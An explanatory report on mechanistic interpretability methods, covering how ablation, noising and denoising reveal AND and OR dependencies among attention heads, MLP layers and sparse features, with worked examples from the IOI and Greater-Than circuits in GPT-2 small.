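# Finding AND and OR dependencies among attention heads and features in transformers

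## Attention heads, features and the experiments that remove them

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. In language models, the usual experiment disables one part and measures how much worse the model does at some task. A large drop in performance suggests that the part matters, but a small drop is harder to interpret because parts can depend on one another. Some parts matter only together, so disabling one does as much damage as disabling them all (an AND gate). Others can do the same job, so performance drops little until the last of them is disabled (an OR gate). Researchers look for such dependencies mainly by disabling several parts at once.

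### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

At each token position, the model holds a long vector of numbers that begins as an encoding of the token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into logits.

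Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token "attends" to certain earlier tokens, meaning it gives them weight, and copies some of what their residual streams hold into its own token's stream. Where a head attends is separate from what it copies, so one head can affect another just by changing where the second one attends. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at one position without moving it to others. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

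Because every component adds its output to the same stream, a head in layer 10 can use the output of a head in layer 2 directly. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Two heads can therefore supply the same information to the same later component.

### Sparse features as a finer unit

A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, work with a smaller unit. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation **x** of the language model as a sum:

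**x** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**

Each **v** is a fixed direction, each f is that direction's strength on the current input, **b** is a constant, and **ε** is the error, meaning the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training drives most strengths to zero on any given input. The directions that remain active are the features, and ideally each stands for one concept, such as a plural subject.

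The error term can be large. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small model, it accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used publicly released autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B and found that it accounted for 6 percent at the first layer but 53 percent at layer 22. To ablate a feature, they set its strength to zero and left all other terms unchanged, including the error, so any information in the error term remained after the ablation.

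Features also far outnumber heads and MLP layers. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani count 234 heads and MLP layers and 425,984 features. The heads and MLP layers form about 27,000 pairs, few enough to test one by one, while the features form about 91 billion.

### A task and a score

Much of the work on dependencies among heads uses one small task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They had GPT-2 small complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A procedure can solve the task in three steps, by listing the names so far, dropping any that appears twice, and outputting the one left.

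The main score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of them. A difference of 3.56 on a given prompt means the model rates "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this score more than the alternatives. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't change it, and contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in it. Contributions don't add up this way in probability. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Two heads that work independently could therefore appear to depend on each other if their effects were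 measured in probability.

### Three ways to ablate a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output while the rest of the model runs as usual. The replacement can be any of three things.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant, which zeroing also removes.

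Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. For example, if a head always outputs some name and the prompt determines which, mean ablation removes the name's identity but keeps the information that a name is coming.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other prompt, so the replacement is a value the model really produces. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that no input produces the mean output.

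The choice of ablation method partly determines what the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero ablation for studies that include the components that make the model predict a name next, and mean ablation for studies that assume the model will predict a name and examine how it selects which one.

### Noising and denoising

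Resample ablation needs a clean prompt, which brings out the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which resembles the clean one but lacks the information the behaviour depends on. For IOI, Wang and colleagues make the corrupted prompts by filling the same sentence template with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These are known as ABC prompts, and they have no right answer because no name repeats.

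Noising starts from the working model and tries to break it:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of each component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, and when the computation reaches the component under study, overwrite its output with the saved one.
3. Let all later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and record the logit difference.
4. Subtract this from the logit difference of an untouched clean run. The result is the damage.

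Denoising starts from the broken state and tries to repair it:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the outputs.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, and overwrite the chosen component with its clean output.
3. Let the later layers compute, and record how much of the clean logit difference comes back.

The experimenter intervenes on a group of components by overwriting all of them in the same run. Noising tests whether the components are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. The rest of the model still has clean information during noising but only corrupted information during denoising, so the two procedures can identify different components when there are AND or OR gates.

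The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction of patching. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each head of GPT-2 small with ABC prompts, one head that helps detect the repeated name ranked second of 144. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the same head was not in the top 26. This is probably because the swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same places, so patching barely changes the head's signal.

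### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find one. They choose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a score and the units to study, such as heads or neurons. Then they patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not depend on.

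Wang and colleagues did this by hand. They looked first for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. They used path patching, a form of noising in which a head's altered output reaches only the later components that the experimenter selects. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

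| Group | Heads | What they do in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as having followed "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the mark that the previous-token heads left |
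| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but push their logits down |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model, and take over when the name-movers are out of action |

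Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name-movers make the model slightly less confident in its predictions, so that it avoids a high loss when it is wrong.

The circuit contains no MLP layers. When Wang and colleagues ablated each MLP separately, GPT-2 small still did the task well, except when they ablated the first. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name now had the higher logit, but they did not investigate this further.

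### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how well a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. To measure it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the other heads and kept 87 percent of the logit difference. Marks and colleagues use a formula that also allows for what a fully ablated model can still do:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

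Here m is the score, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit gets 1.

The 87 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the ablation method. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, the median score was well above 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

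A faithful circuit can still be missing important parts. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the job. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same components are removed from both, so that for every subset K of the circuit C the gap

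|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small, where F is the average logit difference. In the imagined case, let K be the one sub-circuit that the researcher found. The circuit then has nothing left, the model carries on with its spare, and the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole head groups gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added whichever head widened the gap most, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. Those subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit lacked. Marks and colleagues use a test that takes less compute, as does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The test ablates the whole circuit once and checks whether performance falls to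 the level of a fully ablated model. This detects components outside the circuit that can do the same job, but a single run cannot show how the parts inside the circuit depend on one another.

### Idle, or covered for?

If a model does just as well without a certain head, the head may be idle, or another head may cover for it. Before the IOI work, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder one at a time. Only 8 made a statistically significant difference, and in half of those cases the translations improved. Yet when they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, least important first, quality held up until about 20 percent were gone and then dropped sharply. Heads that cover for one another would produce that drop, as would heads that each contribute too little to detect alone,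 but idle heads would not. Single ablations cannot distinguish these cases.

The IOI experiments showed heads compensating for ablated ones. After finding the three name-movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check that they had not missed other heads doing the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated their path patching on the ablated model, heads that had barely affected the logits before were now the main contributors. They called eight of these backup name-movers.

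The eight backup name-movers are a loose group. Wang and colleagues describe their cutoff, an effect of 2 percent, as arbitrary. Four of the heads behave much like name-movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The backups made up only part of the loss. The negative name-movers also pushed less hard against the right answer, and one of them, 10.7, began to push in its favour. The reason for this recovery, which later work calls self-repair, was unclear, but Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

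This history explains why so much research still uses a small model from 2019. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the IOI circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because people worked it out by hand and ablated heads in groups, which is no longer standard practice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, validates six algorithms against it because its heads have known roles. But the greedy search showed that Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit is incomplete, so a method that reports a dependency missing from it may be mistaken or may have found something they overlooked.

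## Testing whether two components form an AND gate, an OR gate or neither

Ablating two components, A and B, one at a time takes three runs of the model: one intact, one without A and one without B. A fourth run, without either, shows how much each component's effect depends on the other.

### The four runs

The table shows the performance that three idealised pairs would produce. A score of 1 matches the intact model's performance, and 0 means the behaviour is gone.

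| Pair | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An AND gate needs both components, and an OR gate needs only one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the OR gate with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would kill. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither shot matters. In an additive pair, the loss from removing both components equals the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

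The pairwise interaction reduces the four runs to one number. If D is the damage from an ablation, then

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

- AND gate: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1
- OR gate: 1 − 0 − 0 = +1
- Additive pair: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The interaction also equals [D(A and B) − D(A)] − D(B). The bracketed term is the damage from losing B when A is already gone, and D(B) is the damage from losing B while A still works. A positive interaction means B matters more without A, and a negative one means it matters less. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the interaction can't show which of the two components backs up the other.

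### Opposite signs in the literature

Some papers compute the interaction on performance instead of damage. If P is performance, this gives

P(both ablated) − P(A ablated) − P(B ablated) + P(intact) = −I(A, B)

An AND gate now scores +1 and an OR gate −1. The rest of this report uses the opposite signs, so a positive interaction is OR-like and a negative one is AND-like, whichever form the original paper used.

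Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both forms in one paper, computing the interaction between two components on damage and the interaction between one component and the rest of the model on performance. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use a form that is positive for AND-like pairs, which they call synergistic. Both groups tested the IOI circuit's induction heads, which help signal that a name has occurred before, together with the S-inhibition heads, which pass that signal on. Aghilar and colleagues report an average synergy of 0.383 for these pairs, the highest of any combination of roles they list. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report negative values for all such pairs, down to −0.503, which agrees with that result because interaction on damage is negative for AND-like pairs.

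The terms "synergy" and "redundancy" are also ambiguous about which gate is present. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablates a set of attention heads and a set of MLP units, separately and then jointly. It subtracts the summed separate effects from the joint effect, as in the formula for I, but labels a negative result redundancy because the two effects overlap. The result for one model, AlphaMed-8B, was −1.806, from a joint effect of about 5.8 and separate effects that summed to about 7.6. This result is AND-like under the damage convention, although circuit researchers often use "redundancy" for OR gates.

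### What noising and denoising one component reveal

Experimenters can tell ideal gates apart by patching a single component, if they patch it in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda worked out the results for AND and OR gates, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended them to the additive case, which they call an ADDER gate.

| Pair | Noise A alone (B stays clean) | Denoise A alone (B stays corrupted) |
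|---|---|---|
| AND gate | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| OR gate | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| Additive | Part of the behaviour is lost | Part of the behaviour returns |

In an AND gate, noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. In an OR gate, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour because B is still clean, and denoising A alone restores it. If a component C combines the signals from A and B and passes on the result, noising C breaks the behaviour and denoising C restores it under either gate.

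The two gates trade places because of a rule of logic. If an AND gate produces the behaviour when A *and* B are clean, then the behaviour is absent when A *or* B is corrupted:

NOT (A AND B) = (NOT A) OR (NOT B)

Denoising starts with the behaviour absent, and with an AND gate it stays absent while either component is corrupted. Denoising an AND gate therefore looks like noising an OR gate. The interaction also changes sign. If we measure how much performance returns, the interaction for an AND gate is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

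Whether two components count as an AND gate or an OR gate depends on which prompt is treated as clean. Suppose two IOI prompts differ only in which name is repeated, so that the correct answer is "Mary" for the first and "John" for the second. If the model answers "Mary" only when components A and B both have their outputs from the first prompt, the pair is an AND gate for "Mary" and an OR gate for "John".

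In a real model, denoising can also miss an OR gate. Suppose A and B form an OR gate whose output is useful only in combination with a third signal. Denoising A then has no effect, because the third signal is still corrupted.

### What the joint ablation adds

Ablating both components in an otherwise clean run avoids that problem. It also separates cases that single noising leaves open:

| Damage from A alone | Damage from B alone | Joint damage | Reading |
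|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Both idle, or covered for by something else |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | OR gate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | AND gate that supplies half the performance |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Additive |

Until the joint run, the first two rows are identical, and so are the last two. (A score that can't fall any further can also make a joint ablation look harmless, a distortion taken up in a later section.)

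More detailed measurements of the intact model don't necessarily distinguish a backup component from an irrelevant one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient (how the output responds to a tiny change in the component) and the effect of ablating it alone. Any score built from these three quantities then gives both components the same value. They differ only after the experimenter removes the component that the backup can replace.

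Chen and colleagues checked that the two approaches agree in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They sorted connections into gate types by comparing the circuits found by noising and by denoising. Then they removed one or two connections into the same receiving component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two connections into an AND gate had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one connection into an OR gate had little effect, and removing two into an additive gate had a much larger effect than removing one.

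### Where gates come from

The residual stream can't form a gate on its own because it only adds. Suppose two heads contribute x and y to the stream and the score is a linear function of the total. Removing x and removing y each change the score by a fixed amount, and removing both changes it by the sum of those amounts, so the interaction is zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a version of this for one component and everything that bypasses it. Their interaction is zero if the later computation is linear plus a constant, or if it handles the two contributions separately and adds the results. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of three factors: how far patching moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves the rest of the stream, and how sharply the later computation curves. Prompts that differ only slightly therefore produce small interactions, even in a model with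 many nonlinear steps.

They also tested 129 small transformers built by Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. Tracr gives each variable of the program its own part of the residual stream, so most contributions are never combined in a nonlinear step. Researchers benchmark circuit discovery methods on such models, but success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle gates.

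**Thresholds in MLP layers.** Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP unit receives the sum. The unit uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let x and y be the two outputs, with 0 standing for an ablated head:

| x | y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
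| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first function is an AND gate because one head alone reaches the threshold but doesn't exceed it. The second is an OR gate because one head alone is enough to reach the ceiling. Chen and colleagues write the second function equivalently as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). With plain ReLU(x + y) and head outputs of 1 and 1.5, the four runs give 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. The damage is 1 from removing the first head, 1.5 from removing the second and 2.5 from removing both, so the pair is additive. The heads function the same way in all three cases, and the unit that receives their outputs determines whether they form an AND gate, an OR gate or neither.

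The interaction also depends on the strength of the inputs. If both heads output 0.75 instead of 1, min(1, x + y) is 1 in the intact run, 0.75 with one head removed and 0 with both removed. The interaction is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.5. If both output 0.5, their sum just reaches the maximum of 1 and the interaction is zero. The same unit can therefore act as an OR gate on one prompt and as an adder on another.

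An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If one position's score falls, the weights of the others rise. Edin and colleagues give an example with three positions, whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose contents are 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If we ablate the first score, its weight moves to the second position, which has the same content, so the output is still 1. The same happens if we ablate only the second score. If we ablate both, the weight moves to the third position and the output is 0. This is an OR gate inside a single head, and it makes the earlier components that set those scores look unimportant when researchers test them one at a time.

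Each attention score is the product of a query from the attending position and a key from the position it might attend to. In another of Edin and colleagues' examples, the query is 12 and the key is 15, so the product is 180. Setting either to zero reduces the product by 180, and setting both to zero reduces it by the same amount, so the query and key form an AND gate. A gradient-based estimate that adds the two separate effects gives 360, twice the actual reduction.

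**Normalisation.** Before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the model computes its logits, an operation called LayerNorm divides the stream by a scale that grows with its length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the division makes everything that remains count for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect for a head with no attention or MLP layers after it:

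change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct token. Suppose this logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects.

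Normalisation can therefore produce a small positive interaction between two heads with unrelated functions, since removing one amplifies the other. But it doesn't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers while holding the normalisation scales at their clean values, the known backups still showed about 80 percent of their usual growth in importance. The average growth for the other heads fell below zero.

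### Chains and converging inputs

Two components also interact when the later one reads the earlier one's output. Suppose that head B reads what head A wrote and that A affects the model's output only through B. Ablating A removes B's input, ablating B removes its effect on the output, and ablating both has no further effect. The result is 1 with both heads intact and 0 in the other three runs. Two heads that never read each other give the same results if both feed a third component that needs both inputs.

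Heimersheim and Nanda count such chains among AND structures, whereas Chen and colleagues define a gate as two or more components feeding the same receiver. The difference matters when explaining a circuit because a chain passes one piece of information through two steps, while converging inputs combine two pieces. The AND-like result for AlphaMed-8B could come from a chain if its MLP units take the attention heads' output as input.

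In a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The head and the neuron form a chain, while the head's output and the embedding of "Peace" (the vector that first encodes the word) converge on the neuron. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding with activations from prompts of random words breaks the behaviour, so every pair of these looks like an AND gate, including the chained head and neuron.

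Denoising distinguishes a chain from converging inputs. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Restoring the head alone does nothing because the neuron still lacks "Peace", and restoring "Peace" alone does nothing because "Nobel" is missing. Two components form a chain if restoring the later one is enough and the earlier one acts only through it. They are converging inputs if restoring each one works only when the other is also clean.

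Path patching tests the connection more directly by noising A's output only where B reads it. This breaks a chain from A to B but has no effect if A and B are separate inputs to a third component. Two heads in the same layer can't form a chain, because neither can read the other's output.

Real circuits mix the two arrangements. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) describes how a small model predicts the next argument name in a function's documentation. If the function defines `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the documentation has just described `size`, the next name should be `files`. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 form a chain that records, at `files` in the definition, that `size` came before it. Heads 0.2 and 1.4 form a second chain that moves `size` from the documentation to the end of the text. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use both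 pieces of information to find `files` and copy it.

The two branches look like the inputs to an AND gate, but Heimersheim and Janiak noised heads one at a time, so they didn't test this with a joint ablation. Head 1.4 would complicate such a test because it does a different job in each branch, and ablating it at every position disables both. To test the branches separately, an experimenter has to ablate it at one position at a time.

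### Partial gates

Measured interactions rarely match the ideal values. Backup is usually incomplete, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that it restores about 0.7 of what the original component contributed. If A normally makes the whole contribution and B is a backup of this kind, the four runs give 1 with both intact, 0.7 without A, 1 without B and 0 without either. The interaction is the joint drop minus the two separate drops, 1 − 0.3 − 0 = +0.7, which lies between an additive pair and an OR gate. Repair also varies between prompts. Rushing and Nanda found that later components sometimes overcorrect, so the model does better with the head ablated.

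If no ablation improves performance, the interaction can't exceed the joint damage, which it equals only when each single ablation is harmless. It also can't fall below the negative of the smaller single damage, which it equals when removing the less important component makes no difference once the other is gone. Comparing a measured interaction with these limits shows how close a pair comes to a full gate.

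In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured damage of 1.082 ± 0.034 from ablating induction head 5.5 alone, damage of 1.214 ± 0.060 from ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 alone, and an interaction of −0.503 between them (ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals). The interaction is a little under half the roughly −1.08 that a full AND gate would produce. When head 8.6 is already ablated, ablating head 5.5 still adds about 0.58 to the damage. We would expect this of a chain with side routes, since head 5.5 also has negative interactions with the other three S-inhibition heads.

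### Why the sign alone does not identify the gate

Components can also block each other, or produce a behaviour only when exactly one of them is active. These relations can have the same sign as an AND or an OR gate:

| Relation | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A produces the behaviour, B blocks it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
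| Exactly one must be active (exclusive-or) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Both or neither must be active | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Blocking gets exactly the same score as an OR gate, although the two components work against each other. Single ablations distinguish the two cases. Ablating either component of an OR gate alone changes nothing, whereas ablating a blocker alone improves performance, so the damage is negative.

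Both relations occur in the IOI circuit. Head 10.2 is a partial backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the three name-movers are gone, an interaction of +0.26. Head 10.7 is a negative name-mover, which pushes against the right answer. Ablating it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 without S-inhibition head 8.6, an interaction of +0.63. Head 10.7 does much of its harm only when head 8.6 is working, so this larger positive value doesn't mean that the two heads can replace each other.

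Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed number can't represent the different ways in which components cooperate. Their proof concerns a three-input exclusive-or, a case for the section on larger gates, and they don't claim that it covers every system. But their remedy is also useful for pairs. They report how much a component adds when it works alone, along with the least and the most it adds in any context. For two components, this means giving B's contribution without A and with A:

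| Relation | B adds, without A | B adds, with A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B blocks A | 0 | −1 |

In both the OR and the blocking rows, B adds one unit less when A is present, so their interactions are equal. Publishing only the interaction therefore loses information that the four separate runs provide, namely whether B is unnecessary or harmful.

### A worked example with measurement error

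Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. Given a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer endings above 32. The score is the average logit of the correct endings minus the average logit of the others. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts and mean-ablated the layers, using averages over prompts whose starting year ends in 01.

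Numbering layers from zero, MLP 1 and MLP 2 gave these results:

- Damage from ablating MLP 1 alone: 0.374
- Damage from ablating MLP 2 alone: 0.517
- Sum of the two: 0.891
- Damage from ablating both: 1.107
- Interaction: 1.107 − 0.891 = +0.216, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ± 0.013

The interval runs from 0.203 to 0.229, well above zero, so chance variation between prompts probably doesn't explain the result. Resample ablation gave +0.194 ± 0.011, so the choice of ablation doesn't explain it either. Ablating MLP 1 does more damage when MLP 2 is also ablated (0.590) than when it is intact (0.374). A full OR gate with the same joint damage would score +1.107, and this pair scores about a fifth of that, so the two layers' effects are mostly additive and the layers are partly redundant.

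Such a narrow interval depends on using the same prompts in all four runs. An interaction combines four averages. If each came from different prompts and had the same independent error, the interaction's error would be twice that of any one average. With shared prompts, much of the variation cancels, because a prompt that is easy in one run tends to be easy in the others. Aghilar and colleagues apply the same idea to the replacement values by using one set of random replacements for all four conditions. They prove that this reduces the error if neighbouring conditions vary together strongly enough.

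The other pairs of layers show why statistical significance isn't enough to establish a gate. The early MLP layers of the Greater-Than circuit were first described as a chain, except that MLP 2 did not rely on MLP 1. A pure chain predicts negative interactions. MLP 0 has clearly negative interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, between −0.286 and −0.391. The interaction between MLP 1 and MLP 3 is −0.039 ± 0.011, which is distinguishable from zero but very small. The interaction between MLP 2 and MLP 3 is +0.134 ± 0.013, the opposite of what a chain predicts, so MLP 2 partly compensates for both MLP 1 and MLP 3.

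These intervals describe averages over prompts. For MLP 1 and MLP 2, an interval of ± 0.013 with 1,000 prompt pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is roughly as large as the interaction itself, so on some prompts the two layers probably don't compensate for each other at all.

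## What patching one component at a time can and cannot establish

Most circuit studies patch components one at a time and rank them by the size of the effect, because testing every pair takes far more compute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions between components still affect these results, even though each run changes only one component. The effect of patching a head depends on whether the rest of the model is running on the clean prompt, as in noising, or the corrupted one, as in denoising.

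### Noising and denoising measure different quantities

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything in the residual stream besides a head's own output the head's bypass. It consists of the stream as it enters the layer, plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. If we treat the head and its bypass as two components, each either clean (1) or corrupted (0), there are four runs:

| Run | Head's output | Bypass | Score |
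|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Clean | Clean | P(1,1) |
| Noising the head | Corrupted | Clean | P(0,1) |
| Denoising the head | Clean | Corrupted | P(1,0) |
| Corrupted prompt | Corrupted | Corrupted | P(0,0) |

The two patching effects are then

noising effect = P(1,1) − P(0,1)

denoising effect = P(1,0) − P(0,0)

Both measure how much the head's clean output adds to the score, the first with a clean bypass and the second with a corrupted one. Subtracting the second from the first gives

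P(1,1) − P(0,1) − P(1,0) + P(0,0)

This is the interaction between the head and its bypass, computed on performance. It equals −I under the damage convention, so

noising effect = denoising effect − I

Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the same identity as NIE = PIE + INT, where the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the noising effect, the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the denoising effect, and INT is −I. The names come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the intermediate variable is the head's output. Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what is here called the PIE, so the term can refer to different quantities in different papers.

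Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) contrast two medical examples in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. High radiation exposure can permanently damage the gonads, which causes infertility even after the exposure ends. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, but in their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. Denoising is like producing the damage without the exposure. This would reveal the whole effect in the radiation case but none of it in the reflux case, because there the damage and the exposure form an AND gate.

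The same algebra splits the total gap between the clean and corrupted prompts:

total effect = effect of restoring the head alone + effect of restoring the bypass alone − I

With a full AND gate, the first two terms are zero and the interaction accounts for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

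### The IOI heads under both measurements

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of an IOI prompt and an ABC prompt. Name-mover 9.9 shows how far apart they can be. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Corrupting its output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction is

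I = 2.575 − 0.294 = +2.281

which is OR-like. (In their notation, INT is −2.281.) Noising therefore registers about 11 percent of what the head can contribute when the rest of the model has no clean information.

The table gives the values for ten of the 144 heads. Rank 1 is the most helpful head and rank 144 is the most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction on damage |
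|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | +2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | +1.558 |
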